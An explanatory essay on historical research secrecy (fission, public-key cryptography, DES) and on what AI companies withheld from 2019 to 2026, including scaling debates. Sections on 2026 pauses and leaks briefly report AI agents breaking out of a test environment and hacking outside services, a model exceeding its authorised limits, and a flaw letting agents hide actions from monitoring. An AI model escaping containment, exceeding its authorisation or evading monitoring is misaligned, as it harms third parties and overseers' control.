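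Waymo's driverless mileage grew about eightfold between October 2023 and January 2025, from 7.1 million to 56.7 million miles, even though driverless cars looked like a failure in 2023 when judged by investment or by Ford's and GM's promises. The technology needed more years than investors expected, as Schank had feared in 1984 that expert systems would, and Alphabet was willing to fund the extra years. If Alphabet had withdrawn in 2022, as Ford did, the United States might have had no large driverless service in 2026, and outsiders could easily have taken that as proof that the cars did not work.

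## Secret research in nuclear physics and cryptography

Waymo's progress was easy to overlook in 2023, but anyone in Phoenix could see its cars on the road. Outsiders have much less evidence when researchers keep their results secret. Archives have now opened on early fission research, public-key cryptography and a code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis, so historians can compare what the researchers knew with what was public at the time.

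### How physicists stopped publishing

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each split releases neutrons that split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, dismissed the idea.

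*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes the pact that Szilard and his friends tried to arrange in the spring of 1939. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would comply and feared losing credit and research money. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published their main result. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

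After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard held back his own paper in February 1940, and Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded Fermi to keep it secret. This mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down, and carbon can do that. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks Fermi's figure might have corrected their mistake.

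In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the same process. Protests from other physicists helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was asking editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published about fission, with no government involvement. The first letter on plutonium reached the Physical Review in January 1941 and appeared in volume 69 (APS News, 2024), which came out in 1946.

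### What Flyorov noticed

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. The Physical Review published their report in 1940. In 1942, as a Red Army lieutenant, Flyorov searched recent foreign journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and the well-known names in the field were missing too. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly building nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet bomb.

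Flyorov's inference worked because fission had been an active subject, with nearly a hundred papers in the first year. Suppose journals published an average of four papers on fission a month, and the number varied only by chance. The probability of three months with none would be e⁻¹², or about six in a million, so something must have changed. If the research had reached a dead end, somebody would probably have reported the failure, and the leading researchers would have begun publishing on other subjects. Instead, the last papers to appear reported progress.

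Other kinds of war work were a more serious alternative explanation. McMillan left Berkeley for radar research in late 1940, so a famous physicist's absence from the journals did not prove that he was building a bomb. TIME reported during the war that the Physical Review had gone from two issues a month to one, and that other journals were getting thinner. A shortage of physicists could explain part of this, but not why one subject disappeared almost completely while the journal kept printing others. TIME also reported that the University of California's atom-smashing research had become secret, so an American reader could learn of the secrecy without having to infer it as Flyorov did.

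Flyorov was right about the bomb partly because of when he looked. Breit's committee began work in mid-1940, more than a year before President Roosevelt approved a serious study of a bomb in October 1941. A Soviet physicist who concluded in the autumn of 1940 that the Americans had a weapons programme would have been wrong. German physicists had stopped publishing even earlier, and Germany never built a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian says that when the armaments minister Albert Speer asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The missing papers were good evidence that specialists thought fission had military importance, but they gave little reason to expect that those specialists would succeed.

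Flyorov's letter may also have mattered less than popular accounts suggest. Holloway says a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, although Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. The Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes the decision to pressure from Soviet scientists as well as intelligence about the Anglo-American project.

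### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people who wanted to exchange coded messages must first share a secret key. Armies had to deliver huge numbers of keys safely, which was expensive and troublesome. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories inspired him. It described a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the recipient knows exactly what he added and can subtract it, so the caller needs no secret.

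Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, proved that the same thing was possible in principle for digital messages. The recipient picks a random key k, uses a published table to convert it into a number x, and sends x openly. The sender encrypts the message using x and a second published table. The recipient decrypts it using k and a third table. If the entries in the tables are random, an eavesdropper has to search for k or for the message by trial and error. With 100-bit numbers, that takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. Nobody could build tables that large, so Ellis had proved that a solution could exist but had not found a usable one.

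Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, supplied one. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. With tiny numbers, it works like this:

1. The recipient picks the primes 5 and 7 and sends only their product, 35.
2. The sender raises the message, 3, to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 12.
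3. The recipient looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by 6, which is one less than the prime 7. The number 5 will do, since 5 × 5 = 25.
4. The recipient raises 12 to the 5th power, which gives 248,832, and divides by 7. The remainder is 3, the original message.

A message larger than 7 would also require the same calculation with the other prime. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, but factorising a large number takes far longer. Cocks estimated that a number N took roughly N^(1/4) steps, so a 100-digit number would take about 10²⁵, or some 300 billion years at a million steps a second. Mathematicians have since found much faster methods, so users now choose numbers of more than 600 digits.

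Malcolm Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) described a different procedure, similar to sending a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second padlock and returns it, the sender removes the first padlock and sends the box back, and the recipient can then open it. Williamson later simplified this into a way of agreeing on a key. Two people start with a public number x. One chooses a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, so both get xᵃᵇ. They keep only the remainders after dividing by a large public number, which makes it hard for an eavesdropper to work out a or b.

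Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in June 1976 and published the same key exchange that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. The public learned of GCHQ's work only in December 1997, when the agency released Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* a few days after he died. GCHQ benefited from this account, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted it.

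GCHQ was not ahead in everything. Ellis admits that nobody there had anticipated Ralph Merkle and Hellman's encryption scheme based on the "knapsack problem", which later proved weak. He also does not claim that GCHQ discovered digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Diffie and Hellman proposed these along with public-key encryption. GCHQ did not use Cocks's method either. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks said the agency had considered it seriously and decided, correctly for the time, that it was too expensive.

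Flyorov's method of looking for missing publications would have failed with GCHQ. Its cryptographers had never published their research, so no papers or names disappeared when they made a breakthrough. A sudden silence is informative only if researchers used to publish, as fission physicists did and as many AI companies did before they began to withhold results.

### A cipher built against an unknown attack

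At about the same time, an IBM team was designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds with a 56-bit key. Its most important parts are eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM published the tables but not the rules it used to design them. Many people suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA), which had advised IBM, had planted a hidden weakness.

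The rules were secret because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, someone has many pairs of messages encrypted and studies the differences within each pair. For example, the four-bit pieces of text 1010 and 0110 differ in the first two places. DES combines each piece with part of the secret key by flipping every bit where the key has a 1. If that part of the key is 1001, the pieces become 0011 and 1111, which still differ in only the first two places. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters the S-boxes without knowing the key.

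The S-boxes then change the difference, and some output differences are more common than others. If all 16 were equally common, each would occur in 2 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. In one S-box, a certain input difference produces one particular output difference in 8 of the 32 pairs. The attacker looks for encrypted pairs whose differences seem to have changed in these likely ways through all the rounds, and uses them to work out parts of the key.

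IBM designed DES so that, for any nonzero input difference to an S-box, at most 8 of the 32 input pairs with that difference give the same output difference. The design also made any pattern of differences pass through many S-boxes. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives a target of at least 1.6 affected S-boxes per round on average, or about 19 in 12 rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, the probability that a pair follows a given pattern is at most (1/4)¹⁹, about one in 275 billion.

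Biham and Shamir presented the attack publicly at a 1990 conference (*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, 1991). They broke an eight-round version of DES in under two minutes on a personal computer. The attack was still faster than trying every key with 15 rounds, but not with the full 16. They later improved it enough to break the full cipher in theory, but it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

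Coppersmith, who helped design DES, wrote that the team knew about the attack by 1974 and kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. He had an obvious interest in clearing DES of suspicion, but the cipher's design supports his account. Its S-boxes resist the attack much better than random ones would, according to an encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library. Outsiders could therefore infer the secret knowledge from a cipher they had used for years, but only after discovering the attack themselves. Designers without that knowledge produced weaker ciphers. For example, the first version of FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was broken by an attack that needed between 100 and 10,000 encryptions of messages chosen by the attacker.

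### A long secret and a short lead

The length of a secret is the time until the public learns who made the discovery first. The length of a lead is the time until somebody outside makes the same discovery. In cryptography the lead was always shorter:

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Acknowledged | Lead | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 | 6 years 5 months | nearly 28 years |
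| RSA-type method | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| Key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | December 1997 | 3 months | 21 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | about 16 years | about 20 years |

The lead in key exchange is a minimum, because Williamson wrote up the method long after he thought of it. The lead in differential cryptanalysis would be about two years shorter if it ended in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL. Still, for most of the nearly 28 years that GCHQ kept a discovery secret, it was concealing only that it had been first. Someone who heard about the secret in 1997 could easily have imagined, mistakenly, that the agency was 28 years ahead of the universities.

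The American lead in atomic weapons lasted longer than the secrecy around the physics. The United States revealed its bomb by using it on Hiroshima in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, an American book on fission could claim by early 1946 that a physicist could work out everything in it from an official account and the open literature. Spies had given Soviet physicists a further head start. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories, and Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that more than 600,000 people were involved by 1951. A lead can disappear overnight if rivals need only pencil and paper to catch up, but it can last for years after everyone understands the idea if they have to build new industries.

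### Secrets that nobody hears about

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often silence hides a success, because the cases are famous largely for having succeeded. Suppose that 10 of 100 secret research programmes achieve something important, and that half of the successes but only 2 per cent of the failures later become well known. Historians would then know of five successes and about two failures, and might think that secret research usually works, although only 10 per cent of the programmes succeeded. The German uranium project is a well-known failure mainly because people feared it at the time and compared it with the American success.

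Official disclosure makes the selection worse. Ellis writes that agencies normally reveal cryptographic secrets only for historical accuracy, and only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. An agency has little reason to publish the history of a method that never worked, and it will keep hiding one that still gives it an advantage.

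## What AI companies have withheld, 2019 to 2026

AI companies used to publish much of their research. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which let any rival copy it. Since then the leading companies have become more secretive, though not about everything.

A company can withhold its *methods* (how it built and trained a model), its *results* (such as test scores or discoveries), or the *system* itself, by refusing access or switching off some functions. Withholding results or systems reduces visible progress, but withholding methods does not if the public can use the finished model.

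### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a paper on the method but released only the smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained their own copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing and released it, six months after OpenAI's announcement.

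In 2020, OpenAI again described its method for GPT-3, including the model's size of 175 billion parameters, but let customers use the model only through its servers. It reversed the 2019 pattern with GPT-4 in March 2023, when it let anyone pay to use the model but left the size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

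A few months later the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI did not confirm. Rivals did not need the number to catch up, and by March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI kept the model's size secret even after losing its lead, as GCHQ had done with its own work.

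### Publication rules and a transparency index

Google's researchers kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that DeepMind had tightened its rules. It now embargoed generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One of the scientists could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under these rules. Some also said that DeepMind was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. DeepMind replied that it still supported publication, and it did continue to publish many papers. An observer who counted papers, as Flyorov had, could easily have missed the change, because it mostly affected the commercially important ones.

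Stanford University researchers have measured disclosure more broadly, scoring AI developers since 2023 on 100 indicators of transparency. A company gets one point for each kind of information it discloses, such as its sources of training data, the computing power it used or the risks it found. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored ten companies from 12 to 54. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

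The fall in the average exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to about 49. Among these nine, IBM, which sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, rose to 95, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* places Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle of the table, and suggests that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

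The index is weak evidence of how capable the models are. A company can lose points for hiding the training data of a model that millions of people use every day, so the score can fall even while visible progress is rapid.

### Restricted and shelved models in 2026

In 2026 companies began to restrict access to finished systems more often, mainly because of the systems' abilities in computer security. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the general public. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it to selected technology companies and other organisations that maintain such software so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also published a long account of the model's test results, which most outsiders could not check.

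Anthropic later made this a regular arrangement, with two versions of the same model. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), only organisations that pass a vetting programme for cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. In August, before the model's release, the company had preliminary evidence that it might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in OpenAI's safety rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said that only a small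 group of testers would get the full functions. Members of the public who tried Astra on such requests would therefore underestimate its cyber ability, though they could still test its abilities in most other fields.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case of withholding in 2026, because the model existed and the public got no access to it. The decision does not mean that the model was much more capable than Astra, since even a small improvement in ability can come with a serious control problem.

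### The pauses of July to September 2026

In the same months that finished models were shelved, OpenAI also paused some of its ongoing work. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI says it immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code.

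On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI said it needed the time to secure its research environments and improve its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued. The largest run was still on hold when Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) appeared on 26 August, but OpenAI later wrote that it had started the run on 28 August.

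Another pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This pause was wider and covered training, evaluation and most internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and restarted on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying this was "11 days" after it had stopped.

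All of OpenAI's announced pauses had therefore ended well before December. But the public learned of the October restart only on 23 October, the date given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Newspapers had reported the pause since late September. Because OpenAI withheld the news that it had ended, newspaper readers would have thought the pause lasted about four weeks, more than twice its actual length.

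Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, but Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* incorrectly describes the November models as Anthropic's first frontier release since that call. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will slow the pace only if its competitors do too.

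OpenAI acknowledged that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two training stops it dated add up to 25 days. Even if each had stopped all progress on its best models, which is unlikely because some work continued, they would have set those models back by less than a month. The delay to the largest run may have mattered more, but OpenAI did not disclose when it had planned to start that run.

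### From internal use to release

For several models there is a record of when they existed inside the company and when outsiders got them:

| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| o1-preview | early August 2024 | September 2024 | about 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | April 2026, selected organisations | 6 weeks |
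| GPT-6 Astra | early August 2026 | September 2026 | 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | shelved | unknown |

The dates are not strictly comparable because they mark different stages. GPT-4's date is when it finished training, in August 2022, and Mythos Preview's is when Anthropic's staff began using an early version, on 24 February 2026. For o1-preview, the date is when outside testers first had versions of the model, according to OpenAI. Each interval is a minimum, since a company can learn a lot from a half-trained model. Still, the intervals seem to have shortened since 2023, probably because several companies now compete closely and lose customers if they delay.

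The table is also biased towards short intervals, because it includes only models that companies released or that reporters heard about. A model that a company quietly abandoned, or still keeps for its own use, would have the longest interval but would not appear.

Specialised systems can stay hidden for longer. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and improves algorithms, in May 2025, it disclosed that Google had been using one of the agent's algorithms to schedule work in its data centres for over a year. Google had no product to launch and no customers asking for one, so it gained more by using the system than by revealing it.

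New methods fall somewhere in between. In November 2023 Reuters reported that researchers at OpenAI had written to the board about a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems. Reuters later identified it as the forerunner of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, but hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method in detail. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with a paper explaining how to train it. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted at least fourteen months from the first report of Q*, but only four months from the release of o1-preview.

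Those last four months are typical. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. This limits how long a released capability stays exclusive. An unreleased one can stay exclusive longer, because rivals without access to the model can't use it to learn what is possible or train their own models on its answers.

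A rough estimate of the hidden gap follows from these intervals. Epoch combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a company's internal models improve at the same rate, its hidden lead in points is

14 × (months of delay) / 12

A one-month delay hides about 1 point, and a seven-month delay, as with GPT-4, hides about 8. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released thirteen months earlier. A typical hidden lead is therefore much smaller than the difference between two generations of public models, and the longest one in the table for a model that OpenAI had not yet announced is about half that difference. By the same formula, the 25 days of paused training set progress back by at most about 1 point.

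The assumption about the rate is the weak part of this estimate. Companies now use their own models for some of their research, and if that speeds up the work, the internal rate could exceed the public one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate them. This warning is about the future and includes no figure for the present.

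### Leaks, staff and chips

Outsiders can learn about a model before its release. In late March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos, Fortune found a draft of the announcement in an unsecured Anthropic data store. The model had been secret for about a month. Such leaks show that a model exists, but they are a poor guide to how good it is, because a draft announcement is written to promote the model.

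Staff take knowledge with them when they leave, and California, where most of the leading American companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders came from OpenAI. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and it released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, the following April. The nine-month delay suggests that Meta needed more than knowledge of the method to catch up.

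A company also cannot fully conceal a system that attacks other people's computers, or one that outside inspectors have examined. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published a review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring.

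Chip purchases are harder to hide, and Anthropic had to describe its own when it prepared to sell shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that by 30 September the company had committed to spending $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. The amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Only $70.7 billion of that was due within the year to September 2027, and some of the rest runs until 2045.

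The division of its current spending tells more about hidden work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated it from the filing:

| Anthropic's spending on computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
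| Share of the total | 52% | 66% |

About two-thirds of Anthropic's computing went into work that customers did not see directly, and spending on that part grew fivefold in a year. If Anthropic's research had stalled, it would have had less reason to increase the spending so fast. But the spending is evidence of effort rather than results, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed."

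The commitments do not prove a secret success either. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the contracts mostly reflect what it expected to need when it signed them. It cannot easily leave most of them. The largest exception is a deal with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. If Anthropic keeps that contract once it is free to leave, that will be better evidence of its expectations than the original signing was.

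The share offering also shows that even compulsory disclosure can be slow. Anthropic first submitted its prospectus to the regulator confidentially on 1 June. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in that version, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October. Anthropic filled in the table a week later, but still did not explain how it divides its computers between research and customers, or what its unreleased models could do.

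### Reasons to boast

Companies that need money, staff and customers have good reasons to announce breakthroughs, and to hint at ones they cannot yet show, which weakens the case that they are hiding large advances. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or up to about $64 billion. OpenAI was keen to advertise the results of a model it had not released, and in October 2026 it published hundreds of the model's mathematics manuscripts.

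AI companies can easily hint at progress they haven't released. At a conference in November 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that in the previous couple of weeks he had been in the room when his researchers pushed back the frontier of discovery. Reuters published its report on Q* six days later. o1 showed the next year that the remark had some basis, but nobody who heard it could have told whether the advance was large or small.

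A company's hint that it has made a major secret advance is weak evidence if companies without one also hint often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has made such an advance, and that it would hint at one 80 per cent of the time if it had and 40 per cent of the time if it had not. After a hint, the probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or one in three.

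Warnings of danger are ambiguous for the same reason, since calling a model dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risks, against 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The law requires companies to list their risks, and Anthropic may have had more to list. Mowshowitz suspects that the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes both the prospectus's claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and its warning that revenue will not keep growing at the same rate.

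Commercial pressure is better evidence than the companies' own statements. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to customers who disliked its recent models and were impressed by Astra. If Anthropic had had a safe and much better model ready that summer, it would have had a strong reason to sell it. It might still have lacked the chips to serve it, because it said demand exceeded its computing capacity. The argument also does not apply to abilities that a company considers too dangerous to sell, as Anthropic considered those of Mythos Preview.

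## The reports that AI had hit a wall, 2024 and 2025

Companies also hold back models that have turned out badly. In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within a week of one another that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had fallen short of expectations. The Information published first, around 9 November. By 21 November TIME, a general-interest magazine, was reporting that the industry's "bigger-is-better gospel" was in doubt.

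That gospel was *scaling*, improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters. In September, OpenAI had finished the first round of training a very large model known internally as Orion. According to the Bloomberg story, which NDTV reprinted, Orion did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, and was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, citing The Information, adds that Orion handled language better than GPT-4 but was not consistently better at programming. Bloomberg's sources also said that Google's next Gemini was missing internal targets. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

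The best-known quotation came from Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. He told Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it. His comment drew attention because he had been a leading advocate of scaling. But Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, pointed out that his new company had far less money than OpenAI and had to convince investors that it could still compete.

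Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall", which Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* took as an apparent denial, but none of the three companies disputed the details. Narayanan and colleagues, who are usually sceptical of the industry, saw no reason to doubt that several companies had trained larger models and not released them. They were not convinced that this proved scaling was finished, because a technical fault in a training run or a long effort to tune a mediocre model would also have delayed a release.

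### Eleven per cent for ten times the computation

Diminishing returns were not news to researchers. A model in pre-training makes errors in predicting the next word, and some of this error is irreducible because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The rest falls as a power of the computation C:

reducible error = A × C^(−0.05)

Here A is a constant, and 0.05 is roughly the exponent that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured in 2020. Ten times the computation cuts the reducible error by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) is about 0.89). A thousand times the computation cuts it by 29 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected the cost of training a leading model to rise from $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion within some years. If the price of computation stayed constant, that thousandfold increase in spending would cut the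 reducible error by 29 per cent.

The curve predicts continued gains rather than a wall, but each gain is smaller and takes more computation. That prediction also depends on the supply of good text keeping up with the computation, and OpenAI's researchers blamed a shortage of text for part of Orion's trouble. Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would.

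Prediction error is a poor guide to how useful a model is. It is an average over all kinds of text, so a large improvement on a few important words, such as the answer to a sum, hardly changes it. Small errors also matter more in long tasks. If a model makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability e, it finishes a task of n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time, for example from 69 steps at a 1 per cent error rate to 138 at 0.5 per cent.

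If mistakes fell only as fast as prediction error, ten times the computation would lengthen these tasks by about 12 per cent. A company that wanted much longer tasks would need another way to reduce mistakes.

### Computation at answer time

OpenAI already had one in o1. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had trained the model to reason at length, so it used more computation on each question. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told a conference that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a favourable example because a program can calculate the consequences of each bet.

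Narayanan and colleagues expected the method to help in other areas mainly where a correct answer is easier to check than to find. Reasoning cannot, for example, teach a model the idioms of a rare language it doesn't know. In the early evidence, o1 beat OpenAI's ordinary models by a wide margin in mathematics, physics and coding, by less in biology and econometrics, and hardly at all in English.

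Checking has limits too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a hard coding problem in 1 per cent of attempts and keeps trying until a program passes a test. Every correct program passes, but so do 5 per cent of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, about 1 correct program and 5 wrong ones would pass, so a program that passes has only a 17 per cent chance of being correct, however long the model keeps trying. In experiments with slightly faulty tests, Narayanan and colleagues found that performance often peaked after about ten attempts and then declined.

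They still expected rapid progress in the short term, because researchers had barely begun to exploit the method. On 20 December, two days after their essay, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1. The announcement received little press coverage.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The November reports were accurate about the models they described. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman called it giant and expensive and warned that it would not break records on tests. OpenAI charged developers fifteen times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, and stopped offering them the model in July. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

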